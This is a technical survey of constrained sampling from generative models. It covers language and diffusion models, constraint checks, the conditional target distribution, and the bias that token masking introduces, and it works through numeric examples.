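# Constrained Sampling from Generative Models with Black-Box Constraint Checks

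## Generative models and constraints that can only be checked

Constrained sampling is the task of drawing outputs from a trained generative model so that every output meets some requirement, such as following the grammar of a file format or describing a molecule that chemists can make. A generative model, usually a neural network, learns a probability distribution from data and draws new examples from it. Ordinary training does not guarantee that these examples meet any particular requirement. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 samples conformed to the required grammar. They wanted the files for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to expose bugs, so the valid files also had to differ from one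 another.

One remedy is to train the model further on valid examples. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (Ta, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) objects that this changes the model and requires another round of training for each new requirement. The alternative is to keep the model's parameters fixed and change only how we draw samples. We call the unchanged model the base model and write p(x) for the probability that one ordinary draw from it gives the output x. A sampling method of this kind can use only the base model and a program that checks outputs.

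### How the models generate

Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The network reads the tokens so far, the prefix, and returns a probability for every possible next token. The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a special end marker. By the chain rule of probability, an output x made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_L has probability

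p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to "1" as the first token, 0.5 to "+" after "1", 0.5 to "0" after "1+", and 0.6 to the end marker after "1+0". The output "1+0" then has probability 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.06. The product needs no further normalization because the probabilities at each step sum to one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists this exact likelihood as a strength of autoregressive models and slow sequential generation as a weakness.

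A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in masked tokens, without a left-to-right order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA. In training, they masked each token of a text with probability t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network learned to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Generation starts at t = 1, with every token masked, and ends at t = 0, with none masked. In each step from t to a smaller value s, the network predicts all masked tokens at once, and the sampler masks a fraction s/t of the predictions again and keeps the rest. With four equal steps, it keeps about a quarter of the predictions in the first step, a third in the second, half in the third and all of them in the last.

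The user chooses the number of steps, which affects the output. Within a step, the prediction for one position doesn't depend on the tokens the sampler chooses for the others. Suppose two-token texts are "00" half the time and "11" the other half. Each position on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a sampler that fills both at once produces "01" or "10" in half its draws, though neither occurs in the data. Filling one position and rerunning the network before filling the other removes this error. *Masked Language Flow Models* (2026) gives such dependencies as the reason these models still need many steps. According to *PIG* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, decoding k positions takes k runs of the network if done sequentially and one if done in parallel.

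Samplers commonly keep the highest-confidence predictions and remask the rest, although Nie and colleagues note that remasking should in principle be random. The number of steps and the remasking rule both change the output distribution, so p(x) is well defined for a masked diffusion model only once both are fixed.

Computing p(x) for a finished text is also difficult, because the sampler could have reached the same text by filling the positions in many different orders. The training loss gives only an upper bound on −log p(x), whereas an autoregressive model gives the exact value (*A Survey on Parallel Text Generation*, 2025). In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) rank multiple-choice answers by a confidence score and warn that it does not estimate likelihood. Their 8-billion-parameter model averages 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for the autoregressive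 Qwen2.5 7B, but its instruction-tuned version trails Qwen's by ten points. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

Images and three-dimensional structures consist of continuous numbers, and for these a continuous diffusion model adds and removes noise where the masked kind adds and removes masks. In the standard construction that Lai and colleagues set out, a data point x₀ passes through many small corruptions

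x_i = α_i x_{i−1} + β_i ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise, β_i sets its strength and α_i = √(1 − β_i²) shrinks the signal to match. After enough steps only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the noise contained in x_i. Generation begins with pure noise and runs the other way: the sampler subtracts a scaled part of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until it arrives at a clean output. Training again supplies only a bound on the likelihood.

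Partial outputs differ across the three families, which affects how they can be checked. An autoregressive prefix consists of final tokens. A partly filled masked sequence has final tokens with gaps between them. In continuous diffusion, every number stays noisy until the end. The network's best guess at the clean result is an average over all the clean results that the noisy values could have come from, and this average may be invalid even if each of those results is valid.

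### Constraints as violation functions

Write C for the feasible set, the set of complete outputs that satisfy every constraint. Some methods only need to know whether an output is in C. Others do better if they also know how badly it fails, and for this purpose Ta and colleagues describe the constraints by a violation map ν(x) = (ν₁(x), …, ν_K(x)), a list of non-negative numbers with one entry per constraint. The entry ν_k(x) is zero when x meets constraint k, and larger for worse violations. An output lies in C exactly when all the entries are zero. A weighted total turns the list into one number:

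V(x) = Σ_k λ_k ν_k(x).

The weights λ_k express priorities, and Ta and colleagues set them to 1 by default. If all the weights are positive, V(x) = 0 exactly when x is in C, so the weights don't change which outputs are feasible and affect only the ranking of infeasible ones. A weight of zero removes its constraint from the total.

A grammar parser is the simplest example. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates all the valid strings of a language. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grammar in which an expression is either a digit (0 or 1) followed by the end marker, or a digit followed by "+" and another expression. The string 1+0+1 parses, but 0++ and +1 do not. Since the parser returns only success or failure, ν is 0 or 1.

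For a logic formula, ν can count unsatisfied clauses. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its conditions holds, and a solution must satisfy every clause. Take the three clauses (a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c). Setting a, b and c all to true breaks only the third, so ν = 1. Changing b to false gives ν = 0. Changing c to false instead fixes the third clause but breaks the second, so ν stays at 1. The count therefore gives some guidance, but it is unreliable. Ta and colleagues use it on random formulas with 7 variables and 45 clauses, where a single change can break many clauses.

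The chemical example is the synthetic accessibility (SA) score from *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009). It runs from 1 for molecules that are easy to make to 10 for very difficult ones. The program breaks a molecule into fragments, gives higher scores to those that are common among about 934,000 known molecules, and subtracts a penalty for features such as unusual ring systems and large size. It then reverses and rescales the result to this scale. With a threshold τ, the violation is ν(x) = max(0, SA(x) − τ). At τ = 4, one of the thresholds Ta and colleagues use, a molecule scoring 5.2 has violation 1.2 and one scoring 3.1 has violation zero.

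The program defines C here, but it only approximates what chemists care about. Ertl and Schuffenhauer compared it with the average judgement of nine chemists on 40 molecules and found a squared correlation of 0.89. That is good agreement on a small test, but some molecules may pass the check and still be hard to make.

Some constraints must hold before others can be evaluated. Chemistry software often reads a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes atoms and bonds. A string with an unmatched bracket doesn't describe a molecule, so it can't be scored. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call such a requirement unrelaxable. The user must either choose a violation value for invalid strings or repair them first. Ta and colleagues repair them, deleting unmatched parentheses and invalid ring numbers before running the scorer.

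### What kind of access a check allows

Discussions of constrained generation often run together four properties that can come apart.

A check is a black box if the user can run it on an output but can't get a gradient or see how it works. Whether a check is a black box depends on the user's access as much as on the constraint. Le Digabel and Wild note that even a simple bound on a variable is classified differently if the user gets it as the output of a simulation instead of as a formula.

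A constraint is differentiable if small changes in its input produce a usable slope. A grammar has no gradient, even when all its rules are visible, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by a small amount. The owner of a neural classifier behind a web service can differentiate it, but a customer who receives only scores cannot.

A yes/no check gives less information about a failure than a graded one. Le Digabel and Wild call the two kinds of constraint nonquantifiable and quantifiable. If a simulator reports only whether power consumption stayed under 100 watts, all failures look alike. If a simulation should run until time T but stops early at time t, the difference T − t measures how close it came to finishing. Le Digabel and Wild also describe hidden constraints, which do not appear in the problem statement. These usually show up as simulator crashes, but a bare failure flag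 or an undocumented error number can also indicate one.

The remaining property is whether a check works on unfinished outputs. A prefix check tests whether a partial sequence can be continued into a feasible one. In the digit grammar, "0+1" passes because adding an end marker completes it, while "0++" fails because no continuation is feasible. A program that predicts how an RNA molecule folds may need the finished sequence. For logic formulas, a partial assignment has failed once every condition in some clause is false, but if no clause has failed yet, checking whether a solution is still reachable requires solving the rest of the formula.

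| Check | Workings visible | Gradient | Answer | Works on unfinished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar parser | Yes | No | Yes/no | Yes, with a prefix check |
| Count of unsatisfied clauses | Yes | No | Graded | Detects some failures early |
| Synthetic accessibility program | Published, but often run as a black box | No | Graded | No |
| Simulator that crashes on bad inputs | No | No | Yes/no | No |

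Sampling methods differ in the access they need to the constraint and the model. Rejection sampling draws whole outputs and discards the failures, so it needs only a yes/no check on finished outputs. Local masking needs a check on prefixes, because it removes every next token that fails this check and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Methods that weight and resample partial outputs need some signal before the output is complete. The usual Markov chain methods compare candidates by their probability under the base model, so they are better suited to models that can compute p(x). Search methods such as SearchDiff, which edits candidates to lower V(x), get little guidance from a yes/no check. Gradient steering needs a derivative or a differentiable substitute.

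Prefix checks can also take too much computation, because they have to cover every token in the vocabulary at every step. The method of Parys and colleagues skips the check at positions where this happens.

### Fidelity and feasibility

The ideal output distribution is the conditional target p_C, the base model's distribution restricted to C and rescaled to sum to one. Let q be the distribution a sampler produces. Feasibility is the share of the sampler's outputs that lie in C, which was 0.4% for the unconstrained SQLite samples. Fidelity is how close q is to p_C. Parys and colleagues use the term this way, while Ta and colleagues also speak of fidelity to the original data.

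Two measures of closeness are standard. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(q ‖ p_C) = Σ_x q(x) log [q(x) / p_C(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. KL(q ‖ p_C) is infinite if the sampler can return an infeasible output. KL(p_C ‖ q) is infinite if the target gives positive probability to an output that the sampler can never return.

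Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event A:

TV(q, p_C) = max_A |q(A) − p_C(A)| = ½ Σ_x |q(x) − p_C(x)|.

This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Taking "the output is infeasible" as the event shows that the distance is at least one minus the feasibility. A sampler with high fidelity on this measure must therefore have high feasibility.

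A sampler can have perfect feasibility and still be far from the target distribution. If the target is uniform over 1,000 valid strings and the sampler always returns the same one, its feasibility is 100%, but its total variation distance from the target is 0.999. KL(q ‖ p_C) is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and KL(p_C ‖ q) is infinite. The size of the gap depends on the target. If the returned string held 90% of the target's probability, the total variation distance would be only 0.1.

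In practice nobody can sum over all valid strings, so experimenters need a substitute. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the base model in place of the target. On feasible outputs p(x) = Z · p_C(x), where the feasible mass Z is the probability that one unconstrained draw is feasible. For a sampler with full feasibility it follows that

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every sampler, so samplers can be ranked without knowing Z, but the distance between the best of them and the target remains unknown. Small samples can also distort the ranking. If q is estimated from observed frequencies and all n sampled strings are different, the estimate reduces to −log n minus the average of log p(x), and a sampler can lower it by favouring strings that are likely under the base model. The calculation also requires p(x), for which masked and continuous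 diffusion models generally provide only a bound.

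## The target: the base model conditioned on the feasible set

Suppose someone samples from the base model, throws away every output that fails the check and keeps the rest. The remaining outputs follow the conditional target

p_C(x) = p(x) · 1[x ∈ C] / Z, where Z = Σ_{x ∈ C} p(x).

The factor 1[x ∈ C] equals 1 if x is feasible and 0 otherwise. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls p_C the gold distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls it the filtered model. For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum.

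For p to be a distribution over complete outputs, generation must end with probability one. Parys and colleagues note that forcing the end marker after some maximum length guarantees this.

For example, suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. The only feasible ending has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Output | Base model | Conditional target |
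|---|---|---|
| A, feasible ending | 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09 |
| A, any other ending | 0.891 | 0 |
| B, feasible ending | 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91 |
| B, any other ending | 0.01 | 0 |

The feasible mass is Z = 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, so about one draw in ten passes. Nine in ten of the base model's outputs start with A, but under the target about nine in ten start with B. Conditioning on the constraint therefore changes how outputs should begin, even though the constraint applies to the finished output.

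The target keeps the relative odds of all feasible outputs, because it divides each of their probabilities by the same Z. B's feasible output is ten times as likely as A's both before and after conditioning. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, the ratio is still 100 under the target. They conclude that the target doesn't distort the model's knowledge, but for the same reason it doesn't correct the model's errors. The guarantee applies only to complete outputs. In the example with A and B, conditioning changes the odds of starting with A instead of B from 9:1 to 1:10.

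### The closest feasible distribution

Infinitely many distributions can have 100% feasibility. The conditional target is the one closest to the base model as measured by KL(q ‖ p). The proof needs only the identity that lets experimenters rank fully feasible samplers without knowing Z:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log Z.

Since −log Z is fixed, only KL(q ‖ p_C) depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p_C, so the minimum is −log Z and only p_C reaches it. Information theorists call p_C the information projection of p, and *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) states the same result for continuous densities.

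In the two-branch example the minimum is −log 0.099, or about 2.31 nats. Always returning B's feasible output gives 2.41 nats, splitting evenly between the two feasible outputs gives 2.87, and always returning A's gives 4.71.

Any fully feasible sampler must depart from the base model by at least this minimum, which grows as feasible outputs become rarer. Kim and colleagues drew 30-token texts from the language model Gemma-2B and accepted those that contained the string "amazing". They measured Z at about 0.0023, or one text in 435, which makes the minimum 6.1 nats. In another test, which used a version of GPT-2, stories with negative openings had to end with a very positive sentence. Z was 0.005, which makes the minimum 5.3 nats.

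Which feasible distribution is closest to p depends on the measure, however. With the arguments swapped, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite for every fully feasible q whenever Z is below 1, so it can't rank them. The total variation distance from p is at least 1 − Z, and every feasible q with q(x) ≥ p(x) throughout C attains this minimum. In the example, an even split between the two feasible outputs ties with the target at 0.901. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, has a different minimizer. *Stochastic Wasserstein Gradient Flows using Streaming Data* (2023) proves that moving every point to its nearest feasible point gives the closest distribution when that nearest point is always unique. The proof above therefore supports p_C only for users who want to keep the model's odds, which minimizing total variation or Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee.

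### Three common substitutes

A search for the most probable feasible output always aims for the same string, while a sampler should return each feasible string with its probability under p_C. The difference is small in the two-branch example, because B's output has 91% of the probability. But the most probable string can have a much smaller share. If it is 100 times as likely as each of the 9,900 other feasible strings, its probability is only 1%.

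Moving an infeasible output to the nearest feasible point also gives a different distribution from the target. If the base model samples from the standard normal distribution and C contains all numbers from 1 upwards, Z is about 0.16. Under the target, outputs average about 1.53, and about 14% of them fall between 1 and 1.1. Nearest-point projection moves every number below 1 to exactly 1, so 84% of outputs equal 1.

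Many diffusion model samplers use such projections. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, warn that repeated projection can collapse samples onto a few nearby feasible points and introduce jumps into data that should be smooth. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, find that projection can push a plausible sample into a region where the model's density is low.

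A prompt that asks for compliance replaces p(x) with p(x | prompt). This usually makes outputs more likely to be feasible but doesn't guarantee it, and it can change the odds among feasible outputs. Kim and colleagues prompted Gemma-2B to use "amazing" and discarded the texts that still lacked it. The remaining texts resembled one another much more than samples from the target did. Their Self-BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences within a set of samples, was 0.156 for five-token sequences, against 0.032 for the target. The word also clustered near the start of the prompted texts, while its position was fairly uniform under the target. If the user would write the prompt anyway, p should mean the prompted model, and the target is that model conditioned on the feasible set. This was the case for the SQLite samples, where the prompt already asked for test files.

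### The soft version

Instead of removing infeasible outputs, one can reduce their probability according to how badly they fail:

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(−βV(x)) / Z_β,

where V is the total violation, β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and Z_β is the new normalizing sum. At β = 0 this is the base model. Feasible outputs have V = 0, so their weights stay at p(x) for every β, and their relative odds never change. The weight of each infeasible output shrinks towards zero as β grows. Z_β therefore falls to Z, and when Z is positive p_β tends to the conditional target.

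The remaining error can be written in terms of the feasibility of p_β, f = Z / Z_β, which is the probability that p_β assigns to feasible outputs. Feasible outputs have the same relative probabilities under p_β as under the target p_C, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 − f, and KL(p_C ‖ p_β) is −log f. As Dymetman points out for yes/no checks, KL(p_β ‖ p_C) is infinite at every finite β, because some infeasible outputs keep positive probability.

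With a yes/no check, V is 0 or 1 and

f = Z / (Z + (1 − Z) · exp(−β)).

In the two-branch example, β = 5 gives 94% feasibility, and reaching 99% takes β of about 6.8. The β required for a given feasibility depends on the base model. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% takes a penalty strength of about 4.4 when Z is 0.1 and about 2.2 when Z is 0.5.

With graded checks, the soft penalty also depends on the size of the violation. A molecule whose synthetic accessibility score is 0.01 above the threshold loses only 5% of its weight at β = 5. Reducing its weight as much as β = 5 does for a violation of 1 would require β = 500. A soft sampler can therefore return many outputs that narrowly fail, and the user still has to check them.

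The soft version is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions q, it minimizes

KL(q ‖ p) + β · (average of V under q).

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this by rewriting the objective as KL(q ‖ p_β) plus a constant, as in the proof for p_C. He traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior and the exponential factor as evidence. In continuous spaces, *Penalized Overdamped and Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2022) uses a penalized density of the same form in place of the constrained one.

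### Fine-tuning towards the target

Kim and colleagues identify two obstacles to obtaining p_C by fine-tuning the base model on its own feasible samples. First, collecting the data takes many draws when Z is small; 1,000 texts containing "amazing" would take about 435,000. Second, the trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can still produce infeasible outputs. Discarding these restores feasibility, but the relative probabilities of the remaining outputs can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient autoregressive model can match the target exactly in every case. They therefore use the trained model only to propose candidates.

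Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a feasible output and 0 otherwise also doesn't favor one fully feasible distribution over another. All such distributions have the maximum average reward, including one that always returns the same string. Adding a penalty for departing from the base model gives the optimization problem above. Its ideal solution is the soft version, which a real network may be unable to represent.

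Dymetman shows the consequence in an example small enough to calculate exactly. Outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and they are feasible if the first token equals the last. The base model has Z of about 0.35. In the trained model, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the model can't copy the first token directly. At β = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 10 it puts 97% on 000 alone, although the target gives about 49% to the six feasible sequences whose middle token differs from the other two. For large β its total variation distance from the target is about 0.67, while another model with the same limitation has a distance of about 0.37.

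The restricted model that minimizes KL(p_C ‖ q) keeps more of the variety, but only 39% of its outputs are feasible. For large β, Dymetman also found the collapse in a model that could represent the target exactly, because training raised feasibility too steeply at the start, so limited capacity is not the only cause.

### When the feasible mass is zero

The target is undefined when Z = 0, which happens if no output satisfies the constraints, or if feasible outputs exist but the base model gives them all zero probability. In the second case, KL(q ‖ p) is infinite for every feasible q, so none is closest to p. Neural language models usually give every finite sequence some probability, but a length limit or a rule that drops unlikely tokens can remove all the feasible sequences.

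Sampling can't establish that Z is zero. After 1,000 failures in a row, a 95% confidence bound still allows Z to be as large as 0.3%, not far below the 0.4% of the SQLite files. The soft version can't establish it either. When Z = 0 and the model has finitely many possible outputs, raising β concentrates p_β on those with the smallest violation, which are all infeasible. They may be useful as near misses, but a sampler should report them as failures.

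When outputs are continuous, an equality constraint such as "these two numbers must be equal" often has probability zero even though feasible solutions exist throughout the output space. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2023) considers a yes/no test of whether two independent normal variables are equal. The test fails with probability one, so conditioning on its success has no solution.

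Rewriting the constraint as an equation gives a conditional distribution, but different equations for the same set can give different distributions. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) shows this with two independent standard normal variables, X₁ and X₂, and two equations for the line X₁ = X₂. Conditioning on X₁ − X₂ = 0 gives X₁ a density proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at x = 0. Conditioning on X₁/X₂ = 1 gives X₁ a density proportional to |x| · exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0.

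The difference comes from the shape of the region that each condition allows within a small tolerance ε. The points with |X₁ − X₂| ≤ ε form a band of constant width around the line. The points with |X₁/X₂ − 1| ≤ ε form a band that widens away from the origin, so it includes relatively more points with large values. Shrinking ε narrows both bands but doesn't change the relative widths along each band.

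Trésor and Lukashchuk resolve the ambiguity by requiring a distance on the space. They weight each point by exp(−a · d²), where d is the point's distance to the feasible set, and let a go to infinity. When the limit exists, the distance determines it uniquely. If the feasible set has positive probability, the limit is p_C for any distance. This weighting is the soft version with squared distance as the violation function. For equality constraints, the choice of violation function therefore partly determines the target. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² and (x₁/x₂ − 1)² are zero at the same feasible points but lead to different distributions.

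Experimenters often accept a small tolerance. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe approximate the correct distribution in their two-dimensional tests by keeping samples whose constraint value is below a small threshold and refining them with a few gradient steps. With a tolerance, Z is positive but can be very small. For the two normal variables, |X₁ − X₂| ≤ 0.01 holds in about one draw in 177, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires about ten times as many draws. The tolerance and the function it applies to are then part of the constraint, so users who choose them differently sample from different targets.

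### Whether conditioning is the right goal

A chemist looking for new molecules may want the very feasible outputs to which the base model assigns low probability. In *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) argue that training data cover only a small part of the valid designs, so models trained on them rarely produce designs outside that part. If a check identifies valid designs exactly, they propose sampling uniformly from everything that passes, so the base model has no influence on the target. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) similarly treats a generative model as an approximation of the space of valid designs rather than of the data, as in ordinary training. Both works retrain the model, but their objection to conditioning the base model applies equally to samplers that leave it unchanged.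 In the two-branch example, a uniform target gives A and B half each, while conditioning gives A only 9%.

Uniform sampling relies heavily on an accurate check. De Santi and colleagues acknowledge that exact checks are rare in scientific discovery and that most checks filter out only some of the invalid designs. A uniform sampler would be as likely to output any invalid design that passes the check as any valid one. A uniform distribution also may not exist. The grammar of digits and plus signs allows infinitely many expressions, and no distribution can be uniform over an infinite list. With a limit of ten digits, half of all valid expressions have exactly ten, so a uniform sampler would produce ten-digit expressions half the time, which is unlikely to be what anyone wants.

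The base model has learned what real examples look like, so it can supply some of the information that a weak check lacks. For weak checks, De Santi and colleagues therefore choose the distribution over passing outputs that maximizes entropy, a measure of spread, minus α times the KL divergence from the base model. For a finite set of outputs, the solution is proportional to p(x)^{α/(1+α)} on C. A very large α gives the conditional target, and α = 0 gives the uniform distribution. At α = 1, B's feasible output is √10, or about 3.2, times as likely as A's, and A's share rises to 24%. The choice of α reflects how much the user trusts the model relative to the check.

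This choice also affects how to judge a sampler. Ta and colleagues count it as an advantage that their search method can reach feasible outputs with little support under the base model. That is reasonable for discovery, but when the target is p_C, returning such outputs more often than their conditional probability lowers a sampler's fidelity.

Conditioning has some experimental support where variety matters. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to approximate the base model's distribution with incorrect answers removed. On a theorem-proving benchmark in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method beat all earlier ones on coverage, which measures how many problems are solved at least once in many attempts. The result favours conditioning over training that concentrates on a few answers, but it doesn't show that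 conditioning would beat a more uniform target distribution.

The case for conditioning is weaker when Z is small, because the target depends on probabilities that the model may have learned badly. De Santi and colleagues note that a model has less information about validity farther from its training data. In the two-branch example, suppose the feasible ending after A should have probability 0.1, but the model learned 0.01. The correct target would give A half of the outputs, but the model's target gives it 9%. Christopher and colleagues define their ideal target from the true data distribution and use the learned model only as a practical substitute. If all the real data satisfy the constraint, conditioning removes the model's infeasible outputs but doesn't correct its errors about which feasible outputs are common.

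For some tasks the distribution hardly matters. A Sudoku with a single solution has only one feasible output, so any sampler that finds it matches the target exactly. A logic formula may have thousands of solutions, but a user who needs only one loses nothing if the sampler favours some of them. But someone fuzzing a database needs many different files, so the same bias could leave parts of the program untested.

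## The probability of completing a partial sample, and the bias of masking invalid tokens

A left-to-right sampler must choose the first token before there is a finished output to check. In the two-branch example, a correct sampler starts with A about 9% of the time, although the base model does so 90% of the time. To calculate the correct probabilities, the sampler needs the completion probability h(s), which is the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix s, produces an output in C.

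For the empty prefix, h equals the feasible mass Z. For a complete output, h is 1 if the output is feasible and 0 if it isn't. In the example, h(A) = 0.01, h(B) = 0.9 and h(empty) = 0.099.

### The exact rule

Write sv for the prefix s followed by the token v. Starting from s, the base model picks v and then ends in C with probability p(v | s) · h(sv). It ends in C by any route with probability h(s). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of v under the conditional target:

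p_C(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s).

These probabilities sum to one because h(s) is the average of h(sv) over the possible next tokens:

h(s) = Σ_v p(v | s) · h(sv).

The probability of a complete output x is the product of the probabilities the rule gives its tokens. The h in each numerator cancels the h in the next denominator, which leaves p(x) · h(x) / h(empty). Since h(x) is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, and h(empty) = Z, this is the conditional target.

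In the example, the rule picks A first with probability 0.9 · 0.01 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09. After A, it picks the feasible ending with probability 0.01 · 1 / 0.01 = 1. A sampler with access to h would therefore draw from the target exactly and never discard an output. Computing h is hard because it requires a sum over all possible continuations.

The derivation doesn't depend on adding one token at a time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state the same rule for steps that add either a token or a chunk of tokens, and call h a value function. It also holds for diffusion models. Let z be the current partial sample, z′ the next one, and h(z) the probability that the remaining steps end in C. The exact step is

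p_C(z′ | z) = p(z′ | z) · h(z′) / h(z).

Probabilists call this Doob's h-transform. In a masked diffusion model, h(z) depends on the network, the number of steps left, and the remasking rule. In continuous diffusion, p(z′ | z) is a probability density.

When a masked diffusion step fills several positions at once, h applies to the whole combination of new tokens. Suppose a model fills two positions in one step, choosing 0 or 1 for each with equal probability, and the constraint is that the two must differ. The exact rule samples 01 and 10 with probability 1/2 each. Removing invalid tokens separately at each position has no effect, because both 0 and 1 can appear in a valid output at either position, so half the outputs still violate the constraint.

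### How masking changes the distribution

Under local masking, which needs only a prefix check, the probability of the next token v is

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · 1[sv can be completed] / m(s),

where m(s) is the total probability of the next tokens that pass. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe this as a yes/no approximation to h, which they call expected future grammaticality. Every prefix with a positive h counts as if h were 1, however small it is.

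In the two-branch example, both A and B can be completed, so masking leaves A at 0.9. It then forces the feasible ending, which the base model would have chosen only once in a hundred times. All the outputs are feasible, but 90% of them start with A, against 9% under the target. The divergence is

KL(p_C ‖ q) = 0.091 · log(0.091 / 0.9) + 0.909 · log(0.909 / 0.1) ≈ 1.8 nats,

and the total variation distance is about 0.81.

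The size of the bias for a particular output follows from the rescaling. Masking divides by m at every step, so the probability of a finished output x is

q(x) = p(x) / [m(s₀) · m(s₁) · … · m(s_{L−1})],

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive prefixes of x. Outputs gain the most when they pass through places where the base model gave little probability to valid tokens. Masking matches the target only if this product is the same for every feasible output.

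*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the bias with a model that generates three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the constraint that exactly one digit is 1. Under the target distribution, 001, 010 and 100 each have probability 1/3. Under masking, 100 has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. This is because each forced digit doubles the string's probability. After an initial 1, both remaining digits must be 0, while the other two strings each contain only one forced digit.

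Even banning a single word has this effect, as Kim and colleagues note. Suppose the base model would write the banned word with probability 1% at every step. Masking then divides the probability of each allowed token by 0.99, so longer outputs gain more. Compared with the target, the odds of a given 100-token output against a given 10-token output rise by a factor of about 2.5. If all outputs had the same length, masking would scale the probability of every allowed output equally and there would be no bias.

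Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, and without constraints it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. The model gave similar probabilities to 0 and 1 as the first digit, and masking kept those probabilities. But once the first digit was 0, the only valid output was 00000, which doesn't end in 1 as the prompt asked. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

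In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through the same example for a model that picks each digit uniformly. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

### Prefixes that never finish

Masking can also fail to produce a complete output. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes JSON and keeps opening braces. Every prefix is valid because enough closing braces would complete it, but the output is invalid if generation reaches a length limit before the model closes them all.

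Masking can make generation run forever even in a model whose own outputs always end. Suppose that after a first opening bracket, the model at each step opens another with probability 0.54, closes one with probability 0.36 and stops with probability 0.1. An output is feasible if all its brackets are closed, and generation ends as soon as they are. Without constraints, the model closes all the brackets about 49% of the time and otherwise stops too early. Masking forbids stopping while a bracket is open, and rescaling raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The number of open brackets now tends to grow. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that it ever returns to zero is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, so one run in three never ends.

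The exact rule avoids this. With d brackets open, h is about 0.49 to the power d, because the model has to close each one. Opening another bracket multiplies h by 0.49 and closing one divides it by 0.49, which changes the probabilities to about 0.26 for opening and 0.74 for closing. Every run therefore ends, after an average of about three brackets.

A remedy that takes less computation is to include the length limit in the prefix check, so that a token passes only if the output can still be completed within the remaining number of tokens. Dang and colleagues do this for constraints that a finite automaton can represent. Such an automaton has a fixed set of states, changes state with each token, and accepts the output if it finishes in an accepting state. They work backwards from the accepting states and mark, for each number of remaining tokens, the states from which acceptance is still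 possible. During generation, they allow only tokens that lead to a marked state.

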